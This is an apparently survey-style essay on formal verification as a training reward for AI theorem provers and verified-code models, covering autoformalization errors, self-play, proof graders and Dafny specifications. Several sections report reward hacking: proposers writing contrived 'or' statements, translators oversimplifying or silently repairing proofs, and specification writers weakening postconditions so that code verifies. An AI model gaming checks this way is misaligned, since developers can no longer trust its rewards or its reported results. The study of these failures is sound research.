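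Something like this happened when Ospanov and colleagues combined a translator with Goedel-Prover-V2. More than a third of the problems the combined system appeared to solve were oversimplified. The back-translation step in Pythagoras-Prover's pipeline should remove some such cases before they reach the prover, though it has the weaknesses described earlier.

### Subjects that translate badly

Errors and rejections are more common in some areas of mathematics than in others. One of the two combinatorics problems that AlphaProof failed to solve in 2024 is about a snail crossing a grid that contains hidden monsters. According to *alphaproof and the imo*, DeepMind's experts needed more than a day to write the statement in Lean. People easily understand what a strategy is, but a formal version has to define it as a function that takes everything the snail has learned so far and returns its next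 path.

A filter on translations therefore changes the mix of subjects. The search by Lu and colleagues reached rates of 84.9% for undergraduate problems and 58% for combinatorics. At those rates, a pool split equally between the two would become 59% undergraduate problems and 41% combinatorics. With a single attempt per problem, the difference would probably be larger. Tolerating mistranslations doesn't help a subject whose problems mostly fail to compile or can't be stated at all.

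*MathAdv* suggests that such a mix may leave provers weaker in some areas than in others. It contains 321 undergraduate and graduate problems from 13 areas, while earlier benchmarks concentrate on contest problems, mainly in algebra and number theory. The Lean version omits 23 problems because Mathlib lacked the necessary material. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 21.9% of the benchmark, far below its 88.1% on miniF2F. The problems may just be harder, but performance also varied a lot between areas, as one would expect from provers trained on an uneven supply.

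### Grading answers written in English

The argument that translation errors don't matter applies to a prover whose task is to prove the formal statement itself. It fails when a developer uses Lean to reward a model for answering a question in English, because the reward then depends on whether the Lean statement matches the answer.

The contest problem that miniF2F weakened to "at most 112" shows how this can go wrong. Suppose that a program puts a model's answer in place of the 112:

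```
theorem max_answer (a m c : ℕ) (h₀ : a + m + c = 12) :
    a*m*c + a*m + m*c + a*c ≤ 500 := by sorry
```

A prover can prove this, so the wrong answer 500 would earn full reward, as would every other number from 112 up. A model trained this way could learn to answer such questions with very large numbers. A program can detect this particular fault by trying two different answers. If the question has only one right answer and Lean accepts proofs for both, the translation must be wrong.

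AlphaProof also had to find answers to Olympiad problems that didn't provide them. A Gemini model suggested many candidates, and the prover tried to prove or disprove each one. Because people had translated the problems by hand, a mistranslation was much less likely to let a wrong candidate through.

Grading a complete English argument is even riskier, because the translator has to preserve the argument's mistakes. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* cites recent research on whether translators silently repair invalid steps. If they do, Lean could accept the repaired proof, and the model would earn reward for its faulty original.

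### Training and testing with the same errors

A translator shouldn't be trained on the prover's success alone. It could increase its reward by making problems easier, which would also increase the prover's reward, so both would appear to improve while the statements matched the original mathematics less and less. Yu and colleagues therefore reward their translator for a proof only if the statement has first passed checks on its form and meaning, though the translator could still be rewarded for a statement with an error that those checks miss.

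Evaluation also needs faithful statements. If a benchmark problem is stated incorrectly, a higher score may only mean that the prover has become better at solving the wrong problem. DeepMind trained AlphaProof on machine translations but had people translate the Olympiad problems. This division of effort was sensible because six statements are easy to check by hand and one bad translation could have changed the medal.

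Hand translation also makes a test less realistic, since most users will start from English. When Yu and colleagues combined their own translator and prover, the system solved 64.3% of miniF2F and 18.0% of their examination problems. The style of a translation may also matter, because provers train on statements written in one style and can struggle with a faithful statement written in another.

Leang and colleagues tested this kind of sensitivity by having a language model write two altered versions of each miniF2F test problem. Every prover did worse on the altered problems. Goedel-Prover-V2 fell from 88.1% to 83.6%, and Pythagoras-Prover, which had trained on similar alterations, fell from 89.8% to 85.0%. But the researchers checked only that the new statements were well-formed. Some may be false, and therefore unprovable, which may explain part of the drop.

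## Training rewards that need no translation

Developers can get more training reward without translating more mathematics. A model can write new problems directly in Lean, so there is no English original to misrepresent. Developers can also train models in English, using a program to check final answers or a second model to grade proofs. If these methods work well enough, translation will no longer be the main way to get more reward.

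### Problems invented in a formal language

*Designing Game of Theorems* (2019) gives an example of why a prover needs invented problems. Suppose a prover practises on 100 library theorems and Goldbach's conjecture, a famous open problem. Once it can prove all 100 theorems, it stops improving, because the conjecture is far too hard and it has no problems of intermediate difficulty. It needs new statements that it can prove and that are useful for proving the conjecture.

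In self-play, a proposer writes formal statements and a solver tries to prove them. The solver trains on its successful proofs, as in expert iteration. The proposer usually earns reward for statements that the solver proves only some of the time. *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) uses one system for both roles and bases new statements on problems the system has already solved.

Rewarding difficulty alone encourages ugly problems. A proposer might write this:

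```
theorem ugly (a b : ℝ) (h : a + b = 2) :
    a * b = 5 ∨ a ^ 2 = 7 * b ∨ a * b ≤ 1 := by sorry
```

Only the last of the three claims always holds, and proving it proves the whole statement. Much of the difficulty is working out which claim to prove, so the solver learns little algebra.

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, saw this happen in a long training run. By the end, over 80% of the proposer's statements had an "or" in the conclusion, compared with under 10% of the original problems, and the conclusions were nearly ten times as long.

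Their remedy has two parts. The proposer starts from a target problem that the solver hasn't solved and writes a simpler, related one. Another copy of the model, the guide, then scores the new problem for its relevance to the target and for clear wording. The proposer's reward is

reward = difficulty score × guide score.

If the solver succeeds on a share s of its eight attempts, the difficulty score is 1 − s. It is 0 if the solver never succeeds or if the problem is among the easiest 30% in the batch. The guide scores in this table are invented:

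| New problem | Successes | Difficulty score | Guide score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long "or" statement | 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.2 | 0.175 |
| Clear special case of the target | 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Clear but too hard | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

Bailey and colleagues used self-play to train a 7-billion-parameter prover on 3,323 target problems. It made millions of attempts and eventually solved more of these problems than a 671-billion-parameter prover that had only four attempts at each and hadn't trained on them. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems is a fairer comparison. It never solved 1,346 of them, and self-play solved almost 10% of those.

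The guide made only a small difference. The solver would eventually solve an extrapolated 67.1% of the targets with it and 65.5% without it, and the researchers advise caution about differences below 1.1 points. Starting from unsolved targets mattered more. When the proposer had neither a target nor a guide, the solver did no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning. A proposer that never trained, like the one AlphaProof used during its Olympiad attempt, helped at first, but the solver soon mastered its problems.

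Self-play therefore needs good targets, and these were machine translations. The researchers started with 5,000 translated problems and removed about a third, which GPT-5 mini judged unprovable because of translation errors. This filter doesn't check for oversimplified problems. Without a target, a proposer has little to guide it towards interesting mathematics. *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025) reports that a system without targets rediscovered a research-level theorem, but names deeper conjectures as a goal for future work.

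The same method works for programs. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) used Verus, an extension of the programming language Rust with tools that try to prove that code meets its specification. The proposer receives twelve specifications, labelled easy, medium, hard or impossible according to the solver's recent success, and writes a new one at a requested level. Verus rejects malformed specifications, which made up about half of the proposals, and checks the solver's programs.

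The solver started from 274 specifications that came from Dafny, another verification-aware language. After self-play, it solved 25.3% of the problems in a separate test set on the first attempt, compared with 11.0% for a model trained only on the original specifications. The difficulty labels gave rough control at best, as the solver's average success rate was 55% on problems meant to be easy and 36% on those meant to be hard. The checker mattered much more, since the solver's average score across all the tests fell from 43.3% to 27.9% when it trained on all its programs, including wrong ones.

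### Matching answers and running tests

The simplest reward for mathematics in English compares the model's final answer with a known one. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) credit this method with taking models to near-perfect scores on some answer-only contests within a year. But the method also rewards wrong arguments that reach the right answer, such as simplifying 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out both sixes. It also can't grade a proof when the problem already states what to prove.

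Unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs, have a similar weakness. Wilf and colleagues give three tests for a sorting program: the lists [1, 2, 3], [] and [3, 2, 2, 1]. A program that reverses a list whenever its first element is larger than its last would pass all three but turn [2, 3, 1] into [1, 3, 2]. More tests would catch this program, but a model in training has many chances to find another incorrect program that passes them.

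### Grading proofs in English

A trained grader can look at the whole argument. Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked experts to score a sample of the proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). They then trained a verifier model to list a proof's faults and predict the expert's score. If the verifier followed the required format, its reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the expert's.

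If the expert scored a proof 0, the verifier could still earn full reward by inventing a fault and also scoring the proof 0. The researchers therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the listed faults exist and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so an analysis with an invented fault no longer earned full reward. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, although the meta-verifier also supplied those ratings.

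The verifier then supplied the reward for a model that writes proofs and assesses them itself:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score.

A model that writes a worthless proof gets a reward of 0.24 if it admits this and describes the faults accurately, but 0 if it claims the proof is perfect.

As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training examples. In the last two rounds, the models labelled these examples without human help. The verifier examined each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked any faults it reported. A proof got full marks if the meta-verifier confirmed none of them. Shao and colleagues found that these labels agreed well with expert judgement, but an error that the verifier always overlooks would enter its own training data as correct mathematics.

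The resulting model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-level result, and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam contest, where the best human score was 90. Experts confirmed these results. The search began with 64 proofs per problem and 64 gradings of each proof.

Google DeepMind had already reached gold level at the same Olympiad with natural-language reasoning. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes how existing models also solved five problems when a program had them repeatedly check and revise their proofs. ByteDance's Seed-Prover solved five as well, working in Lean. A year after AlphaProof's silver-level result, informal methods did at least as well as formal ones on these problems.

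*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models on 350 Olympiad-style proofs that experts had marked. Their accuracy in telling correct proofs from incorrect ones ranged from 71% to 89%. GPT-5.4 accepted 8 of the 197 incorrect proofs and rejected 33 of the 153 correct ones.

Accepting 4% of incorrect proofs matters more on a hard problem, because most attempts are incorrect. If only 5% of a model's proofs were correct and GPT-5.4 graded them with the same error rates, about half of the proofs it rewarded would be wrong. A grader trained for the job, like DeepSeek's, might do better. However, the proofs in this test came from GPT-4o, an old model whose mistakes are probably easier to spot than a current model's.

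### Checking single steps in Lean

FaithSieve tries to improve such grading by having Lean check parts of an English proof. Checking only the final theorem wouldn't work, because a strong prover might find its own proof and skip the faulty step. FaithSieve therefore works like this:

1. A language model splits the proof into small steps and rates how suspicious each one looks.
2. For the earliest suspicious step and some of the steps before it, the model writes down exactly what has to be true, along with the assumptions available at that point.
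3. A translator turns each of these claims into Lean, and an LLM judge scores the translation for faithfulness.
4. If the score is high enough, a prover tries to prove the claim or refute it. (A simple calculator handles plain arithmetic.)
5. The model combines the results and names the first wrong step, if there is one.

In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a proof establishes that 12a − 2b = 20 and 9a + b = 14, then concludes that a = 4/3. Lean proved that this conclusion is false. Adding twice the second equation to the first gives 30a = 48, so a = 8/5. The paper's English explanation mistakenly gives 4/5, but this doesn't affect the Lean proof.

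With GPT-5.4, FaithSieve gave exactly the right verdict, including the location of any error, for 81.4% of the Olympiad proofs. GPT-5.4 alone managed 72.3%. But the improvement is less useful for training than it looks:

| Olympiad proofs | GPT-5.4 alone | FaithSieve |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proofs rejected (of 153) | 33 | 14 |
| Incorrect proofs accepted (of 197) | 8 | 8 |

FaithSieve rejected far fewer correct proofs but accepted just as many incorrect ones. In the earlier example with 5% correct proofs, 46% of the rewarded proofs would still be wrong.

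The method also depends on translation. When Wang and colleagues loosened the faithfulness check, accuracy fell to 70.9%, slightly worse than GPT-5.4 without Lean. Even the normal check was weak, accepting 13 of the 20 unfaithful statements in a sample that experts reviewed. FaithSieve used about 137 times as many tokens per problem as a single GPT-5.4 query. Extra computation alone doesn't seem to explain its advantage, since a smaller model that graded repeatedly in English with a similar amount of computation did not match it on another test set.

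Translating an entire proof also risks the silent repairs mentioned earlier. Gui, Yang and Shi tested seven models for this in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (June 2026). They made 2,637 small edits to the English proofs of 744 problems. Each edit changed a number or symbol or deleted the reason for a step. For example, if a proof went from 2x + 3 = 17 to 2x = 14, an edit might change the 14 to 16. A faithful translator would write `2 * x = 16`, and Lean would reject the step.

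When a number or symbol in a proof was edited, most models put the original back. Among outputs that clearly matched either version, four provers and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the edit only 6.3% of the time on average. Two systems built for translating proofs, ProofBridge and ProofFlow, followed it 41.8% and 26.1% of the time. In one case the edited proof rewrote 4 as 5², and ProofBridge wrote 2². Models also tended to fill in reasons that had been deleted from the proof.

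The models followed edits to theorem statements more often than edits to proofs. On miniF2F, ProofBridge kept 78.6% of changed numbers in statements but 39.4% of those in proofs. Harmless rewording also affected accuracy. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B correctly translated 1.2% of the miniF2F proofs in their original wording and 12.7% after one kind of paraphrase.

The prompts asked for Lean that compiles, which may have encouraged repairs. Gui and colleagues suggest that other instructions could help. For now, a reward based on such translations would often go to faulty proofs.

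### Soundness, coverage and cost

| Source of reward | How a wrong attempt could earn reward | What it covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented formal problems | A bug in the checker | What the formal language and its library can state | Many attempts; Wilf and colleagues' main experiment took a day on eight GPUs |
| Final answers | Bad reasoning reaches the right answer | Problems with a known answer | Very low once the answer is known |
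| Unit tests | The tests miss the fault | Programs that can run on test inputs | Low once the tests exist |
| English proof grader | The grader misses an error | Any written proof, in principle | Expert labels, then repeated grading |
| Lean checks of single steps | The translation hides an error, or no check covers it | Steps that the library can state | About 137 times the tokens of one grading |

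Only problems invented directly in a formal language keep the kernel's guarantee of a correct proof without any translation from English, but they are limited by the gaps in Mathlib. Graders that work in English can cover subjects that Mathlib lacks, so they are the more serious alternative to translation.

### Whether training still needs formal reward

The results from 2025 suggest that models can learn to write rigorous proofs without Lean. Shao and colleagues add that better informal reasoning has helped formal provers, because a model that can work out an argument informally needs fewer attempts to write it in Lean. A developer might therefore train a model mostly in English and use Lean only to check finished proofs.

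The main objection is that nobody has shown that an English grader stays reliable on proofs anywhere near as long as Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has about 13 million lines of Lean. The Olympiad proofs in Wang and colleagues' test had a median of 14 small steps. People also can't read enough of such a long proof to check the grader.

This is a strong reason to check long proofs formally, but a weaker reason to use formal reward in training. A model might learn to reason from graders of English proofs, learn Lean from existing libraries, and combine the two. It would still get little practice at arguments too long to grade in English, whereas the kernel can score every lemma in such arguments. Each of the thousands of lemmas behind the Fermat proof could serve as a practice problem, even though people had to check only the final theorem against its English meaning.

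## Producing specifications for verified code

A mathematician who publishes a proof also writes down the theorem, so a translator has a statement to formalize. A software repository may contain code, comments and tests, but often nothing that states exactly what the code should do. Someone has to write that specification before a proof checker can be used to reward a model for correct code, and writing it often means deciding things that the original programmers left open.

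### The specification and the proof hints

Dafny, a verification-aware language, lets programmers write specifications next to the code. This method adds up the whole numbers from 0 to n, and closely follows an example in *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026):

```
method SumTo(n: int) returns (total: int)
  requires n >= 0
  ensures total == n * (n + 1) / 2
{
  var k := 0;
  total := 0;
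  while k < n
    invariant 0 <= k <= n
    invariant total == k * (k + 1) / 2
  {
    k := k + 1;
    total := total + k;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition, which limits the inputs. The `ensures` line is the postcondition, which states what must be true of the result. These two lines are the specification, and the programmer has to get them right because Dafny checks the code only against them. If the postcondition mistakenly used n · (n − 1) / 2, a model could write a loop that stops one number early, and Dafny would accept it.

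The `invariant` lines only help with the proof. Dafny can't run the loop for every possible n, so it needs facts that hold before the loop starts and after every pass. Both invariants hold at the start, when k and `total` are 0. If `total` equals k(k + 1)/2 before a pass, the pass adds k + 1 to it, which gives (k + 1)(k + 2)/2, so the second invariant still holds for the new k. The loop ends when k reaches n, and the second invariant then becomes the postcondition. A model can safely guess at invariants, because Dafny rejects the ones it can't prove and the specification stays the same.

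*ATLAS* (Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2026) describes how Dafny checks a method by working backwards from the postcondition. For code s and postcondition Q, it computes the weakest precondition wp(s, Q), which is the least that must be true beforehand for s to finish with Q true. If s is `total := total + k` and Q is total = 10, for example, then wp(s, Q) is total + k = 10. An automatic solver called Z3 then tries to show that the stated precondition P is enough:

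P ⇒ wp(s, Q)

When Z3 fails to prove a condition, programmers can add invariants, assertions or lemmas as intermediate steps. Z3's automation saves a lot of work, but anyone relying on the result has to trust Dafny and Z3, which are much larger programs than Lean's kernel.

Verus similarly puts specifications in the Rust source and uses a solver for the routine proof steps. In Rocq, as in Lean, the specification is usually a separate theorem about the program, and a person or model has to write the proof, using tactics to automate parts of it.

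### How little specified code exists

Breen and colleagues searched GitHub in June 2026 and found about 400 million Python files but only 120,000 Dafny files. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites only 779 results for Dafny, which are probably repositories. Much of this code is unsuitable for training. *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) collected public Dafny code and kept only about 1,200 samples after cleaning.

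Verified code is harder to count in Verus and Rocq. Verus code sits in ordinary Rust files, so a search by language doesn't separate it from other Rust. Rocq's packages together are larger than Isabelle's main archive, but they include a lot of mathematics.

Benchmarks were also small until recently. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) lists 782 programs in DafnyBench, the largest earlier Dafny benchmark, and 223 in the largest earlier benchmark that includes Verus. By comparison, one Lean benchmark of mathematics has 98,734 theorems. The paper's survey doesn't cover Rocq programs, and PutnamBench is the only benchmark it lists that uses Rocq.

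Some of these specifications are incomplete. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of solved tasks in Dafny, Verus and Lean, and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated. Many of the weak ones were in Verus. There seems to be no comparable figure for Rocq, or for public code in any of these languages.

Writing specifications by hand is slow. Yan and colleagues cite a figure of about 220 hours for two computer scientists to specify 50 entry-level programs, or 4.4 hours per program. Proofs of large systems have taken far longer. Yan and colleagues put the proof of seL4, an operating system kernel, at about 20 person-years. Erfan and colleagues give 11, which probably leaves out work on general tools.

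### Why most repositories have no specifications

A program runs just as well without a specification, so until recently the main reason to write one was to prove something about the code. For most software, this wasn't worth the effort. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that the expected cost of bugs was lower than the cost of the proofs that would prevent them. Much of the cost of bugs also falls on users rather than developers.

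Tests are good enough for most applications, and they are easier to write than specifications because each one covers a single case. A programmer can test that a booking system rejects one particular double booking without deciding what should happen in every other situation, whereas a specification has to cover them all. The written requirements are often too vague to determine what should happen in each situation, so a faithful translation would have the same gaps.

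Kleppmann expects AI to make proofs cheap. That would give programmers a reason to specify new code, but it wouldn't recover the intent behind existing code.

### Making specifications in bulk

Programming contests are a convenient source, because each problem comes with an English description and tests, and often a solution too. Bakšys and colleagues started from about 12,800 such problems with Python solutions. Specifying them all by hand at 4.4 hours each would take one person about 28 years of full-time work. Their system, ATLAS, does it like this:

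1. A language model writes a Dafny specification and some tests for the problem.
2. Dafny checks the syntax, and further checks compare the specification with known inputs and outputs.
3. ATLAS freezes the specification, so that the model can't make the problem easier later.
4. The model writes the code and proof hints. It may add postconditions, but it must keep all the original ones and leave the preconditions unchanged.
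5. The program has to pass both Dafny's verifier and the tests.

This produced 2,751 verified programs. The success rate fell from 47% on easy problems to about 20% on the hardest, but the successes in the table with these rates total 4,417, so they must have been counted differently.

Bakšys and colleagues split the results into about 19,000 training examples of tasks such as writing a specification from English or repairing a failed proof. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on these examples raised its score on DafnyBench, which tests filling in missing proof hints, from 32.4% to 56.9%. Its score on DafnySynthesis, which tests writing whole verified programs, rose from 15.8% to 65.8%. ATLAS used the programs as worked examples, but its frozen specifications could also serve as problems with a verifiable reward.

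Re:Form starts from code alone. Yan and colleagues had a language model translate Python programs into Dafny and add specifications, with up to ten rounds of repair at each stage. This gave them about 16,300 examples, compared with the 1,200 from public Dafny code. They then trained models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to read a program and write its specification, first with some fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning that used Dafny's verifier for the reward. As training continued, more of the verified specifications were stronger than the reference ones. The trained models also beat much larger commercial models on a new test made of chains of functions that call each other.

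A specification written this way describes what the code does, which may not be what the programmer wanted. If a bug made `SumTo` leave out the last number, a model could write the postcondition n · (n − 1) / 2, and Dafny would verify it. Yan and colleagues suggest separately translating the English request into a second specification and checking whether the two are equivalent, but their experiments cover only the translation from code.

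Training a model to write programs that meet given specifications requires good specifications. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, used Dafny tasks derived from Python problems. After Tan removed tasks with weak or exploitable specifications, training with several rounds of verifier feedback raised the share of verified programs from 9.7% to 31.1%.

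Another way to get specifications is to translate them from one verified language to another. The original is already formal, so there is less room for misunderstanding, but differences in number types still cause problems, since Dafny's integers have no size limit and Rust's can overflow. Bursuc and colleagues used language models to translate specifications between Dafny, Verus and Lean, and another model to judge the results. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) later reused only 423 of their Lean tasks. It kept some that came from Dafny and Verus, but excluded groups whose specifications came from English documentation or informal Python code.

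Translation also adds fewer new problems than the total task count implies, because the same problem may appear in three languages. The benchmark has 10,868 tasks that passed its quality checks, but about 6,400 if each source is counted only in the language with the most tasks.

Tests can also help a model write a specification. Faria, Trigo and colleagues tried this on 110 Dafny programs in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026). Dafny has to prove each test's expected result from the specification alone, rather than by running the code as a normal test would. One test searches for 3 in the list [1, 4, 4, 6] and expects −1, meaning "not found". If the specification requires only that any valid position returned must contain the number, the test fails, because the specification would also allow −7.

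With Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 working in parallel, 50.9% of the programs passed on the first attempt and 98.2% within eight rounds of repair. Proof hints were few but caused a disproportionate share of the difficulty. However, the programs were short and already had human-written tests suited to this method, which most repositories lack.

*Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes agents that study a whole codebase, choose what to specify, and write and prove the theorems in Lean with almost no human work. On three codebases, they produced over 1,200 theorems and found real bugs in a drone autopilot. The bugs are better evidence that the approach is useful than the number of theorems, since an agent that chooses its own specifications can easily prove useless theorems.

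Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, kept a person in charge of the specifications. Claude drafted them from published descriptions of algorithms and pointed out ambiguities. Once a person had approved a specification, the software locked it and every definition it used, because changing a definition could weaken the specification without changing its text. They verified 37 complex algorithms this way, many within hours or a few days. These algorithms had published descriptions and standard definitions, which most code in a company's repository lacks.

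### Vericoding and its successors

Bursuc and colleagues use the term "vericoding" for writing a program and its proof from a formal specification. Their benchmark contains 12,504 specifications, including some faulty ones that they kept for research on repair. They tested nine models, usually with five attempts per task.

| Language | Specifications | After quality checks | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
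|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 2,334 | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 2,334 | 2,166 | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 6,368 | 17.9% | 26.8% |

The Lean success rates exclude 4,006 tasks from a collection with weaker specifications. The best model scored 38.0% on those tasks. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that the low scores in Lean come mostly from training that focused on mathematics. The mix of tasks also differs between languages, so the rates don't measure only how difficult each language is.

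On 157 tasks, the models did no better when the formal specification came with an English description, perhaps because the specification already contained what they needed.

Later systems did much better at some of these tasks. Breen and colleagues' agent, AxDafny, restored the missing proof hints for 92.7% of DafnyBench, up from about 68% for the best model in 2024. Breen and colleagues also wrote Dafny specifications for 250 harder contest problems. GPT-5.5 solved 11.6% of these in one attempt, and AxDafny solved 56.4% by repeatedly correcting its work. But when they ran the verified programs on the original contest tests, only 32 of the 75 programs for easy problems passed. The rest ran out of time or memory because the specifications covered only results, not speed.

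VeriContest, a benchmark from May 2026, tests the stages separately on contest problems in Rust. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, report the original scores for GPT-5.5 with one attempt per problem:

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Write the program from the English description | 92.2% |
| Write the specification from the English description | 48.3% |
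| Prove in Verus that a given program meets its specification | 14.0% |
| Do all three from the English description | 5.3% |

So in May, proofs were a bigger obstacle than specifications. By October, Serbanuta and colleagues had proofs for all 1,007 problems. Their company's tool translates the Rust code and its specification into Lean, where Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 resulting theorems in about 35 hours. The total cost was $1,792, with a median of $1.20 per proof.

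This result isn't directly comparable with the 14.0%, because the agents used a newer model, could run Lean as often as they liked, and had up to 40 official checks for each theorem. The switch from Verus to Lean doesn't seem to explain the result, though, because Opus 5.5 working in Verus failed on only one of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs.

The result also depends on the translated specifications. The benchmark's tests confirmed 658 of them, and reviews of others found no errors. But reviewers checked only a sample of 40 from two groups totaling 178 specifications. Serbanuta and colleagues didn't repeat the test of writing specifications from English, so the 48.3% figure may also be out of date.

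Larger projects may still be difficult. Tan built a benchmark from an existing effort to verify curve25519-dalek, a Rust cryptography library, and his preliminary results on it in May were weak.

### Why proofs have advanced faster than specifications

A model trying to prove something gets a reliable verdict on whether each attempt is valid, and usually an error message that helps with the next one, so it can keep trying without a person's help. There is no equally reliable way to check a specification or the translation of a theorem. Better models and more computation therefore help more directly with proofs than with specifications.

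The change has been quick. In May 2026, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach reported in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* that people still had to find their project's loop invariants. In October, Serbanuta and colleagues reported that Opus 5.5 found an invariant for a function that reverses a number's digits, and finished the proof in about two minutes. That function is simpler than much cryptographic code, but the model had not seen the benchmark's own proof.

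Many of the most impressive verified programs also had a short, natural specification. For the Lean version of zlib, described earlier, it is in essence:

decompress(compress(data)) = data

Nobody had to describe how compression works, only that decompression undoes it.

kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* reports that the same project's module for reading ZIP archives had no theorems, and that a 156-byte file could crash it. The file's stated compressed size was several exabytes, and the program tried to reserve that much memory. The standard unzip program first checks the stated size against the actual file. A full specification of the archive reader would have to cover this and many other kinds of damaged or malicious file, which is much more work than writing the equation above.

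Cryptography has a similar advantage, because designers define protocols mathematically before anyone programs them. Klaus and colleagues translated Rust code from two cryptographic projects into Lean. They took specifications from existing Lean libraries where possible and wrote the rest by hand. For one operation, they proved that the Rust code gives the same result as the library's definition.

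One function in Klaus and colleagues' project decides how far to shrink some data in each round of a protocol. An AI prover proved two theorems about it, which state that its result never exceeds a chosen maximum and never exceeds the distance left to the target. These limits matter for the protocol's safety, but they don't determine the result, since a function that always returned 0 would also satisfy them. Klaus and colleagues report that people still had to design the specifications and choose the right mathematical concepts.

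Making proofs easier to produce also changes which specifications are useful for training. When Serbanuta and colleagues tested several models on ten of their theorems, the four strongest proved all ten at every effort setting. As with easy mathematical problems, a model learns little from a task it always solves. GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, proved between zero and eight, depending on the setting, so the same specifications could still help train a weaker model. The strongest models would need harder specifications, which are likely to come from larger systems with less obvious requirements.

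De Moura expects AI to draft specifications from English, but he thinks a person will still have to read each one and confirm that it is what they meant. Serbanuta and colleagues' agents produced 38 proofs an hour. A reviewer who needed ten minutes per specification could approve only six an hour.

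## Checking that a specification says what the programmer meant

A program that Dafny has verified can still do much less than its author wanted, because Dafny compares it only with the specification. Suppose that a programmer wants to sort a list of integers, and the postcondition requires only that the output be in order:

```
method Sort(input: seq<int>) returns (output: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j ::
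    0 <= i < j < |output| ==> output[i] <= output[j]
{
  output := [];
}
```

Dafny accepts this method, which returns an empty list whatever the input. An empty list has no two elements in the wrong order, so it counts as sorted. The programmer forgot to require that the output be a rearrangement of the input, which takes one more line:

```
  ensures multiset(output) == multiset(input)
```

A multiset records how often each value occurs but not the order, so [3, 1, 3] now has to become [1, 3, 3]. For integers, the two postconditions together determine the output.

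A specification that only requires the output to be a sorted rearrangement of the input integers doesn't determine how the program sorts them or limit how much memory it uses. A program that tries every possible arrangement until it reaches a sorted one would also pass verification, although a list of 20 numbers has about 2.4 quintillion arrangements. If the programmer later sorts customer orders by date instead of integers, the specification also leaves open whether two orders from the same day keep their original sequence. Some callers depend on this property, which is called stability.

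### Soundness and completeness

A specification is sound if every program that meets it behaves as intended, and complete if every program that behaves as intended meets it. (Some researchers call a specification "incomplete" when it is too weak, which in these terms makes it unsound.)

Let P(x) be the intended condition on an input x, and Q(x, y) the intended relation between x and the output y. If the written versions are P′ and Q′, the specification is sound when, for all x and y,

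P(x) ⇒ P′(x), and

P(x) and Q′(x, y) ⇒ Q(x, y).

So the written precondition has to allow every intended input, and the written postcondition has to rule out every wrong output. For completeness, the same conditions must hold with the two specifications exchanged. If the programmer cares only about the result of sorting, some possible specifications compare like this:

| Written specification | Sound | Complete | Consequence |
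|---|---|---|---|
| The output is in order | No | Yes | A program may return an empty list |
| In order, and a rearrangement of the input | Yes | Yes | |
| The same, but the input must not be empty | No | Yes | A program may crash on an empty list |
| In strictly increasing order, and a rearrangement | Yes | No | No program can sort [3, 3] |

An incomplete specification is easier to notice than an unsound one, because a correct program fails to verify against it. An unsound specification makes the task easier, and the verifier gives no warning. In the extreme case, the preconditions contradict each other and any code verifies, as with a vacuous theorem.

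### Rewarding code for meeting its own specification

If a model writes both the specification and the code, and earns reward whenever the code verifies, weak specifications earn reward more easily. A specification for sorting should require that the output is in order and that it is a rearrangement of the input. Proving the second postcondition for a sorting loop takes invariants and perhaps a lemma, while a program that returns an empty list satisfies the first without either. If the model got a verified program on 40% of attempts with both postconditions and on 95% with only the first, training would make the weaker specification more common, and it would favor a specification with no postconditions even more.

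Yan and colleagues saw this while training Re:Form, whose models write specifications for existing code. When the reward depended only on valid syntax and on whether Dafny verified the output, more outputs verified, but their specifications grew weaker. The model dropped clauses that Dafny couldn't prove and kept trivial ones.

They therefore added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference. Dafny has to prove that the reference precondition implies the new one and that, for inputs the reference allows, the new postcondition implies the reference postcondition. These are the two soundness conditions, with the reference used in place of the programmer's intention. The extra reward stopped the decline in quality but slightly lowered the share of outputs that verified. On 300 programs made of functions that call each other, reinforcement learning with this reward raised the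 share of the 14-billion-parameter model's specifications that were at least as strong as the reference from 4.7% to 7.7%.

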